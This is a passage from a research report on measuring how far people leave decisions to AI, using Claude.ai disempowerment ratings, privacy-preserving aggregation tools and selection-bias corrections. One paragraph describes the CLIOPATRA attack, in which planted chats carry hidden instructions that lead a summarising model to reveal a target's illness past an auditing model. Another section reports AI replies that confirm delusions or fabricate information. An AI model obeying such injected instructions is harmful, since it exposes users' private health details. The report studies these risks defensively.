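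*AgentLogs* (2026) links sessions of a cloud coding agent on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, to the changes proposed in those sessions and to what later happened to the proposals. This can help show what people did with the agent's work. It also avoids a bias that *AgentLogs* identifies in *SWE-chat*. Developers in *SWE-chat* had to install a logging tool and save its records, which favours successful sessions. *SWE-chat* estimates that if 20 percent of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100. Neither dataset is much use for studying decisions outside programming.

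### Rating the potential for disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of personal decisions, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal whether these conditions hold, so they rated the potential for each kind of distortion at four levels of severity.

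| Level | Reality distortion potential | Value judgment distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI gives accurate information and corrects errors | AI helps users clarify their own values | User stays in charge, or the task is technical or low-stakes |
| Mild | AI lets a minor error pass | User occasionally asks what the AI thinks is right | User seeks direction on minor decisions |
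| Moderate | AI validates questionable beliefs | User regularly relies on the AI's moral verdicts | User regularly delegates some significant decisions |
| Severe | AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | User systematically hands over moral judgment | User hands over many decisions across areas of life |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 percent of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on the three scales and on four amplifying factors: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence and treating the AI as an authority. If it rated the potential for distortion as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as a user who sent a message the AI had written and then regretted it.

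Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health care and of those on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software. Actualised distortion, meaning distortion with visible signs that it had happened, affected beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and actions in 0.018 percent. The researchers detected none for value judgments.

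The action cases most resemble displaced judgment. In the most common pattern, the AI wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner, and the user appeared to send it unchanged. But disempowerment and displaced judgment are different concepts. Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to an AI isn't in itself disempowering. Someone who knowingly leaves a decision to the AI and gets a result that fits their values isn't disempowered in this sense. A user can also be disempowered while making every decision alone, for example when the AI confirms their belief in a conspiracy.

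The low rate for software is also partly a result of the definitions. Technical work counts as "none" for action distortion, and the screen removes most of it, no matter how many decisions an agent makes. The 0.076 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI displaces judgment.

The study also rates each conversation separately, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. If someone brings 50 decisions to the AI in one long conversation, that conversation may receive a severe rating, but the same decisions spread over 50 conversations could receive 50 mild ones.

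### User approval and the rise over time

Claude.ai keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study longer trends the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions, partly because those signs often include regret.

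User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether handing a judgment to the AI was harmless, particularly for beliefs. But the comparison doesn't show that people like being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues caution that each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. A user may have liked the AI's sympathy and ignored its verdict.

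The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Topics with high rates became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too, so the change in topics can't explain the whole rise. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took place over several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause.

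One of their possible explanations is that better models changed who gives feedback. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about failed tasks and 20 conversations with disempowerment potential. If better models reduce the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the 20 conversations rise from 2 to 2.5 percent of the sample. The trend justifies studying ordinary traffic over a longer period, but it isn't evidence that ordinary traffic changed the same way.

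### How closely the ratings match a person's

One person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with Opus 4.5's. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person in 74 percent of cases and a rating within one level in 96 percent. Agreement was lower for action distortion than for most other scales.

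"Within one level" is a loose standard when there are only four levels. A classifier that labelled every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Two people who picked levels at random, with equal probability, would be within one level of each other 62.5 percent of the time. The standard also counts confusing moderate with severe as a success, even though the headline figure depends on that boundary. Only one person labelled the conversations, so there is no way to know how closely two people would have agreed.

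The screen seems to be a smaller problem. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, it removed about 12 percent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Correcting for that loss would raise the 0.076 percent figure only to about 0.086 percent. The true loss could differ, because the test used Opus's ratings as the benchmark and a sample in which the screen let through nearly three times as large a share of conversations.

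### Why rare events produce false alarms

False alarms matter more, especially when the event being counted is rare. Suppose the true rate of an event is 0.05 percent, or 500 in a million conversations, and a classifier catches 90 percent of real cases. The table uses the formula for misclassified shares, introduced for delegation, to show what the classifier would report at three levels of specificity.

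| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Observed rate | False alarms as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 450 | 9,995 | 1.04% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 450 | 1,000 | 0.145% | 69% |
| 99.99% | 450 | 100 | 0.055% | 18% |

In the middle row, the classifier wrongly flags only one ordinary conversation in a thousand. Yet the observed rate is almost three times the true one, and about two thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms. It would also understate a trend. If the true rate doubled to 0.1 percent, the observed rate would rise only from 0.145 to 0.19 percent.

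The screen in the Claude.ai study prevents some false alarms, because conversations it removes can't later be wrongly rated as severe. But the 0.076 percent of the sample rated severe is only about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated as severe 1 percent of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms. If it wrongly rated 0.1 percent, false alarms would make up only about a tenth of the 1,140. Fifty hand-labelled conversations are too few to distinguish these error rates. Even if Opus had made no such error in 50 conversations that weren't severe, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

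This doesn't show that 0.076 percent is too high. Many of the errors would presumably be moderate conversations rated as severe, and moderate conversations are still a cause for concern. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The figure is good evidence that such conversations exist and cluster in personal topics, but weak evidence of their exact number.

### When misses matter more

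The researchers argue that their figures for actualised distortion are likely a lower bound. Harm may leave no sign in a transcript, because a user may act on the AI's advice and never return to mention it, or may never realise that anything went wrong.

The argument is sound about missed cases, but the figures are a lower bound only if false alarms are fewer than misses. Suppose 10 percent of people who act on distorted beliefs say so in the same conversation, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those. It then finds 9 percent of real cases. If the true rate is 0.5 percent and false alarms make up 0.003 percent of all conversations, the observed rate is 0.048 percent, about a tenth of the true rate. If the true rate is 0.02 percent and false alarms make up 0.046 percent of all conversations, the observed rate is still about 0.048 percent, which is more than double the true rate.

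Sharma and colleagues tested these classifiers on only a handful of positive examples. They reason that if the classifiers were prone to false alarms, the search for those examples would have turned up many false positives. That is reassuring, but it isn't a measurement of the error rate.

The lower-bound claim seems safer for beliefs than for actions. The researchers looked for actualised distortion only in conversations already rated moderate or severe, and their detailed analysis covered 7,200 such conversations for beliefs and 13,172 for actions. If those were all the moderate or severe conversations in the sample, the classifier found actualised distortion in about 10 percent of the belief conversations (720) and 2 percent of the action conversations (270). A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would then account for a tenth of the belief cases but about half of the action cases.

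Classifiers generally produce more false alarms than misses when an event is rare and visible in the text, as severe distortion potential is, and more misses when the event usually leaves no evidence in the text, as when someone acts on advice after closing the chat. For common ratings, such as the 8 percent in relationships and lifestyle, both kinds of error matter less than where the classifier's threshold between mild and moderate falls.

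A company can estimate what share of flagged conversations are false alarms by having people read a random sample of those it has permission to view. A sample of 200 would put the estimate within about seven percentage points, whereas measuring a specificity near 99.9 percent directly would require reading thousands of ordinary conversations. To find misses, the company would have to ask a random sample of users, some weeks later, whether they acted on the advice and whether they would do so again.

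## Turning private conversations into publishable counts

To check a label, someone has to read the conversation it describes, and the companies let very few people do that. Everyone else sees counts and short descriptions. The companies produce these through privacy-preserving aggregation, publishing group statistics without exposing any single conversation. The method they choose affects what anyone can later learn about displaced judgment.

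### Why companies don't release the logs

The clinic manager's ranking session contains three people's job applications. Deleting their names wouldn't make it safe to publish, because a former colleague could recognise a nurse from her ward, qualification and two-year career gap. The applicants also never agreed to share anything with an AI company.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's aggregation tool. For the paper, a model rated 5,000 conversations for privacy, and about 10 percent contained details that could identify a person or a specific group, such as a small company. The paper gives other reasons for not relying on human readers: some chats are distressing, and users send millions of messages a day. It also mentions that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. Withholding figures for that last reason protects the company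 rather than its users, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing figure was withheld to protect the company or its users.

### How Clio works

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, processes a conversation in six steps.

1. A small model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The manager's session might become "rank applicants for a nursing post". Ordinary software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
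2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups the summaries around a chosen number of centres, often thousands.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Because of the account rule, one person's hundred chats can't form a cluster.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
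6. A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or small group. A description that narrows the field to a few thousand people passes.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The manager's session adds one to the count for a cluster with a title such as "Screen and rank job applicants". If a question has fixed answers, Clio skips the clustering and tallies the answers.

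### How Clio performed in tests

Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since each synthetic chat started from one assigned topic. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate, and 93 percent of the half chosen at random. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests.

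The 94 percent accuracy figure applies to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures don't cover questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt, so the 94 percent can't support a claim about who made a decision.

In the privacy test, about 10 percent of raw conversations contained identifying details, compared with 1.5 percent of summaries. No cluster description scored below 4. The model that scored the text had correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples. But Clio uses the same kind of model to filter its output, so a leak that the model doesn't detect would pass both the filter and the test.

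In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found such a leak in a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with public ones and simulated an attacker who knows a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker plants chats similar to the target's so that Clio clusters them together. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, 49 planted chats and the target's own are enough. The attacker also hides instructions in the planted chats that prompt the summarising model to name the illness. The attack worked on many of the targets in a small dataset and on few in a large one, and the auditing model failed to catch the leaks.

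Anthropic replies that a real attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the study's question or dates, and those chats would then have to be picked in a random sample of a huge volume of traffic. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks with the published clusters and couldn't identify any user, although Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't consider planted chats. The risk to an ordinary user is probably small at present because the attack is hard to carry out, but nothing in Clio guarantees that a summary can't leak private information.

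### Google's clusters and OpenAI's fixed labels

| | Anthropic's Clio | Google's ATLAS | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| First protection | Model omits private details from its summary | Filters strip personal details before any summary | An automated tool strips personal details |
| Grouping | Clusters of similar summaries | Clusters, then matched to official categories | Fixed lists of labels |
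| Minimum size | Set for accounts and for conversations | 10 users per cluster | 100 users per published result |

Iscenko and colleagues describe filters that remove contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information. A model then summarises the text, Google discards the full version, and a model summarises the summaries in each cluster. Removing health information before summarising may make medical decisions harder to study. If a nurse asks which of two patients to see first, the filter could delete the symptoms that make the question a clinical judgment.

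OpenAI's method, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, passes the messages through five classifiers, each with up to 333 predefined labels. Researchers don't read the messages, and no model writes free text that could leak a detail. A rare combination of labels could still point to one person. The labels also cover only what their designers expected. If none exists for choosing between people, the counts won't show a rise in such requests, whereas Clio might show it as a new cluster.

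### What a minimum group size removes

Minimum sizes protect small groups by hiding them, and this can bias the totals. Suppose a publisher drops every task with fewer than 50 conversations. Its sample has 10 common tasks with 800 conversations each and 100 rare tasks with 20 each, which makes 10,000 conversations. Users leave the main decision to the AI in 20 percent of the conversations about common tasks and 50 percent of those about rare ones. The true share is

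(0.2 × 8,000 + 0.5 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 26 percent

The published table would show 10 of the 110 tasks and a share of 20 percent. If users delegated less in rare tasks, the error would go the other way, and a reader couldn't tell its direction from the table.

Dividing the data by place removes even more. If midwives have 200 conversations nationwide, with 60 in the most populous state and 140 spread across the other 49, the national count passes the threshold but probably only one state's does. On a map, midwives in the other states would appear not to use AI.

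A publisher can fix much of this by reporting everything it dropped as one category. In the example, that category would have 2,000 conversations and a delegation share of 50 percent, which restores the correct total without revealing any rare task. Anthropic merges clusters that are too small, which keeps more conversations in the data, but some published clusters therefore combine unrelated activities. It also plans to raise its minimums substantially. Unless it also applies the new minimums to old data, rare uses of Claude may seem to disappear between releases.

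### Differential privacy

A minimum size also doesn't hide numbers that readers can work out by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations reported as 70 percent low frustration and 29 percent medium, so the remaining conversation must have been high. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise to the results. Let M be the procedure that turns data into published results, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation. M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

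Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, adding the manager's conversation to the data can make any published result at most 1.65 times as likely. So a reader of the results learns little about whether her conversation was included, whatever else they know about her.

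For a simple count, the publisher can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero. If one person can change the count by at most one, its standard deviation is

√2 × 1 / ε = √2 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8

About 95 percent of the time, the noise changes the count by less than 6. A cell of 4,000 conversations would then appear as a number between 3,994 and 4,006, which is a negligible difference. A cell of 5 could appear as anything from −1 to 11, a range too wide to show whether a rare use had doubled or stopped.

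Noise and suppression both make small cells less reliable, but errors from noise go in both directions and tend to cancel out when cells are added up. That advantage shrinks if the publisher replaces negative counts with zero, because the errors in rare categories then tend to be upward.

The calculation also depends on how much one person can change a count. If the manager has 50 conversations about ranking applicants, protecting all of them together takes 50 times as much noise as protecting one, with a standard deviation of about 141. Publishers can avoid adding this much noise by limiting how much each person contributes to a count. Slides from Google, published by the computing association USENIX (2026), describe a system that does this, with ε = 1 for each user when finding which labels occur.

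### What a formal guarantee costs

The guarantee is easier to provide for counts, but *Urania*, a Google paper by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), extended it to written descriptions of clusters. Urania summarises and embeds conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when choosing the cluster centres and when measuring each cluster's size. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations. The guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions to protect privacy.

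Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chats. Urania captured 72 percent of the copy's topics at the loosest privacy setting and only 8 percent at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. With no noise, Urania captured 91 percent, so most of the loss at the strictest setting came from the privacy protection.

Even the strict setting has a fairly weak formal guarantee. The privacy budgets of its steps add up to ε = 5, which means one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely. That is a worst-case limit, and actual leaks should be far smaller.

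The descriptions also became vaguer. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Models that compared the two systems' descriptions still chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), in which Google applied Urania to real conversations about generating images, cites this result as evidence of quality. The evidence is weak because both sets of descriptions averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored each set separately.

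Liu and colleagues also tested for leaks by running both systems on 100 invented conversations, with a medical one present in half of the runs, and trying to tell from the descriptions whether it was there. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always being right, the score was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the Clio copy, so neither leaked much in this test. The planted-chat attack was more demanding. Urania made the attacker's guesses much less reliable at ε = 25, but at ε = 50 the attacker could still extract some illnesses with confidence.

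### Guarantees or thresholds

A formal privacy guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It holds even if the attacker plants chats or later obtains other data about the same people, and the privacy budgets of successive releases add up to a known total. Requiring at least 50 conversations behind each published count offers none of this, since an attacker may have written 49 of them.

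Thresholds have the advantage of keeping more detail. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich descriptions, and Urania's results support this. With 3,700 clusters, a regulator might spot a new way people hand over decisions that they would miss with 300.

Formal methods can also lose the connections between attributes. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods, notes that earlier work mostly publishes each attribute separately. Suppose such a release reports that 10 percent of conversations concern hiring and that users state no criteria in 30 percent. A study of judgment needs the share of conversations in which users ask about hiring without stating criteria, but these figures show only that it is between 0 and 10 percent.

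For large counts in fixed categories, including combinations chosen in advance, adding noise reduces accuracy so little that publishers have few reasons not to do it. Open-ended clusters are more useful for discovering what to count. Anthropic similarly advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, but its reason is that two runs of its tool on the same data produce different clusters.

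### What privacy costs the study of judgment

The most serious loss is that nobody can see one person's reliance grow. Suppose equal numbers of people join a service each month, stay for three months, and have the same number of conversations each month. They leave 10 percent of their decisions to the AI in their first month, 30 percent in their second, and 50 percent in their third. The average across all users is always 30 percent, the same as if nobody's habits changed. Each study using Anthropic's tool draws its own random sample, and the company says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows people over time.

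Outsiders also can't recheck the labels. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the three outside teams wrote questions for Claude to answer about some 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It withheld all results from one question from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected the wording was faulty.

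The Stanford team reported that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations. That figure bears directly on displaced judgment, but it depends on how Claude interpreted "consequential". Readers who define the term differently can't relabel the conversations to see how the figure changes.

Summaries can also hide errors. If the summary of the manager's ranking session mentions only the invitation, every label based on it will miss the ranking, and readers of the published data can't detect the omission. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but each goes into a single cluster.

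Anthropic also warns that its tool's descriptions tend to make conversations sound worse than they are, partly because the prompt slightly favours cluster names that describe harm clearly. The tool may label a correct but unhedged answer "overconfidence". Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. Asked "Which decision did the user hand over?", it would presumably name a decision even if the user only wanted a leaflet translated, so such a question needs "none" as a possible answer.

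### Recovering some of what is lost

A company can recover much of this information without publishing anyone's chats. It can link survey answers to the same person's conversations on its own servers and release only group results, as Anthropic did with its 2026 survey. Anthropic's terms for its interview studies also allow it to combine a participant's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and to analyse one person's interviews together to see how their views change.

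A company could also measure growing reliance on AI by analyzing users' histories on its own servers, without publishing them. For each of 4,000 consenting users, software could calculate how much the share of decisions left to the AI had changed over a year, and the company could publish only the average. Since one person's share can change by at most 100 percentage points, the noise added to that average at ε = 0.5 would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points.

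In data donation, users export their own chat history and give it to researchers, who then don't depend on the company for access. Researchers can follow a person over months and recheck every label if the consent covers it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. The two sources roughly matched on how much people used ChatGPT but differed on how they used it. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the logs, and one-line prompts were 42 points less common. The median number of task types was four in the logs and two in the survey.

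These differences suggest that people forget short exchanges, which may well be where they hand small decisions to the AI. But Voncken didn't link survey answers to individual logs, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between the two groups. Donors are also volunteers, and people who leave embarrassing decisions to an AI may be the least willing to take part. A donor can't consent for other people, so if the manager donated her own messages, the applicants' details would still have to be removed.

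Public datasets let anyone check a classifier against full transcripts. The best known is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic had its outside teams test their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and many attempts to test a model's limits in another public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M. These datasets are useful for comparing definitions of delegation, but they can't show how common delegation is on ChatGPT or Claude. Publishing transcripts also carries risks, and WildChat's maintainers have since removed several sensitive chats.

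Someone inside a company has to check its statistics for errors. Anthropic already allows a small number of employees to read conversations for limited purposes, including checks on its safety systems. Two of them could independently label a random sample of conversations, first from the full transcripts and then from the summaries alone. Publishing both sets of error rates would show how much information the summaries lose, without revealing any conversations.

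The strongest privacy protection could prevent even this check. The system that the USENIX slides describe hides the data from both the analyst and the operator. If a classifier in such a system mislabelled half the rankings as editing, nobody could discover it by reading the conversations. A company that adopts this design would have to test its classifiers at every release on chats that a separate group of users has agreed to let people read.

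## Correcting for who uses the platform

Even accurate labels and safe counts describe only the people who use a product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared the occupations in Anthropic's data with those of American workers. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs, but Anthropic's classifier matched only 0.7 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 to their occupations. Such gaps can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the people or conversations observed differ from those a claim is about. If the underrepresented workers also delegate less, the delegation share in Claude conversations could overstate the share across the workforce, even if it is measured accurately.

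### How people drop out of the data

Many workers never enter the logs because they don't use AI. In survey data from 2024 that Yin and Ogut reproduce, 55 percent of computing workers and 52 percent of managers had used generative AI at work, compared with 10 percent of food preparation workers. Workers who do use AI are spread across products. Among those who used it at work, 73 percent used ChatGPT, 46 percent Gemini and 12 percent Claude, and some used several. These shares have probably changed a lot since, but each company still sees only the use of its own product.

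The company then decides which accounts to include. If a hospital moves its staff from personal accounts to an enterprise plan, their messages disappear from OpenAI's Signals, even if they use ChatGPT exactly as before. The sampling dates also affect the results. Coursework fell from 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12 percent in the week of 5 to 12 February 2026, and Anthropic attributes some of the fall to students' winter breaks. Rules on minimum group size then remove more of the rare uses.

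Finally, a sample of conversations counts heavy users many times. Imagine 90 people who have two conversations a week and delegate in 20 percent of them, and 10 people who have 50 a week and delegate in 60 percent. The heavy users produce 500 of the 680 conversations, so 49 percent of all conversations involve delegation. Averaging over people instead gives 24 percent. Both figures are correct, but the 49 percent describes conversations and shouldn't be read as the rate for a typical user.

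The mix of users also changes over time. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to refine their work with Claude and much less likely to hand over whole tasks. Signups rose around February 2026, bringing in more casual users. Newcomers like these could raise the delegation share even if no individual delegated more than before. Anthropic's comparison also doesn't prove that people delegate less as they gain experience, because early adopters may always have worked differently and people who gave up on Claude are no longer in the data.

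### Why a larger sample does not help

A million conversations may seem too many to be misleading. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why size is little protection. For any sample, however someone collected it, the difference between the sample average and the population average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between the quantity and whether a case gets into the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves into the sample.

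Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. Surveys covered about 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, and the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a survey was about −0.005. This small correlation made the estimate of his support no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400 people.

The same arithmetic applies to conversation logs. Suppose workers make 100 million decisions with AI in a week and leave 40 percent of them to the AI, so σ is 0.49. A log covers 1 million of these decisions, and ρ is 0.01. The error is then 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.49, or about five percentage points. The margin of error for a random sample of a million is about 0.1 points, so a publisher who reported that margin would understate the error about fiftyfold.

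Analysing ten million conversations from the same product would shrink the margin of error but would not reduce the five points. The company samples at random from its own traffic, so a larger sample only brings the figure closer to the average for that traffic. In the formula, ρ rises with f and cancels the gain from the larger sample.

Vaccination surveys show how large the problem can be, because their estimates could later be checked against official records. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 percent on average, even after weighting, while one with 2,700 responses was off by 14 percent. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* reports similar results in the United States, where two very large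 online surveys overestimated uptake by 14 and 17 percent, and a much smaller one by 5 percent.

Meng concludes that researchers who combine sources should give small but high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests. The much smaller survey by Bick and colleagues is therefore probably better evidence of who uses AI at work than any company's logs. But its respondents come from an online panel, so it isn't a random sample either.

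### Reweighting to the workforce

Survey statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it, counting underrepresented groups more and overrepresented groups less. For occupations, Yin and Ogut use a representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of the platform's conversations / share of employment

A ratio of 1 means that an occupation appears in the logs in proportion to its employment. The table shows the ratios calculated from the February 2026 figures.

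| Occupation group | Share of US employment | Share of Claude.ai conversations | Ratio | Share of business API records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Education | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
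| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

An analyst can reweight the data by dividing each conversation's weight by its occupation's ratio. A computing conversation on Claude.ai then counts as about a tenth of a conversation, and a food preparation conversation counts as more than twelve conversations.

This can change a delegation share a great deal. Take an economy with only three occupations.

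| Occupation | Share of conversations | Share of workers | Ratio | Conversations delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 80% | 20% | 4 | 60% |
| Teachers | 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Cooks | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 20% |

Counting every conversation equally gives a delegation share of 0.80 × 60 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 20, or 53.5 percent. Reweighting to match the workforce, without changing any conversation's label, gives 0.20 × 60 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.50 × 20, or 31 percent.

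The 31 percent would be the delegation share if every worker had the same number of conversations and the cooks who don't use AI behaved like the few who do, so it mostly describes a future in which everyone uses AI at work. If 50 percent of programmers, 40 percent of teachers and 10 percent of cooks use AI, weighting each occupation by its number of AI-using workers instead gives 39 percent. That is the right figure for a claim about people who use AI at work. For a claim about traffic, the unweighted figure is right.

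The ratio also combines several kinds of difference. Per worker, computing has about 120 times as many Claude.ai conversations as food preparation, but in the 2024 survey, computing workers were only about six times as likely to have used AI at work. The remaining factor of about 20 must come from which product people chose, how often they used it, changes since 2024, and errors in matching conversations to occupations. Dividing by the ratio removes all of these, including real differences in how much people rely on AI.

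### Observed exposure

Labour economists usually turn logs into a score for each occupation and then look for changes in jobs or wages. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced such a score, observed exposure, which combines what AI could do with what people are seen using Claude for. They calculate it in four steps:

1. They take an existing rating of whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a task takes.
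2. A feasible task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude.
3. A covered task gets full weight if the use is fully automated, and half weight if it is augmentation.
4. They average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

For example, a clinic manager might spend 30 percent of her time on correspondence that Claude automates, 20 percent on budgets that managers work through with Claude, and the rest on tasks that rarely appear in Claude's data. Her occupation would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

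Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely to count. The zero is presumably accurate for many of them, but it can also mean that people in a job use another company's product. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which a language model could speed up but which never appeared in Claude's data.

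The score, which Massenkoff and McCrory present as a measure of displacement risk, relies on Anthropic's automation and augmentation labels, so it reflects how much work people hand over to AI more than how many decisions.

They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. The government's forecasts of job growth to 2034 were also 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure.

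Every step of the calculation involves choices, such as how much use is enough to count. Massenkoff and McCrory report that different choices hardly change the ranking of occupations. That is reassuring about the method, but all of those checks still use data from Claude's users.

### One analysis with ten measures

Yin and Ogut varied the data source by building ten measures of AI exposure: five from the raw shares of conversations on Claude.ai and the business API, three from Anthropic's observed exposure score, which they call the composite, and two from Microsoft's Copilot study. They ran the same analysis with each measure on the American Community Survey from 2015 to 2024, a panel of 13.1 million person-years, where a person-year is one person's answers in one year.

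The analysis tests whether employment changed more in exposed occupations than in others after 2022, allowing for differences in occupation, state, year and worker characteristics. The table gives the estimated change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The last column leaves out the two worst pandemic years.

| Measure of exposure | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
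|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Business API, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| Business API, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Anthropic composite, as published | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Anthropic composite, February 2026 usage | −0.155 | −0.001 |
| Anthropic composite, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
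| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

With all years included, the estimates vary depending on the platform data, and the largest of the ten is 22 times the smallest. Yin and Ogut report a factor of 1.9 for all ten measures, but that fits only the eight without reweighting, which run from 0.116 to 0.222.

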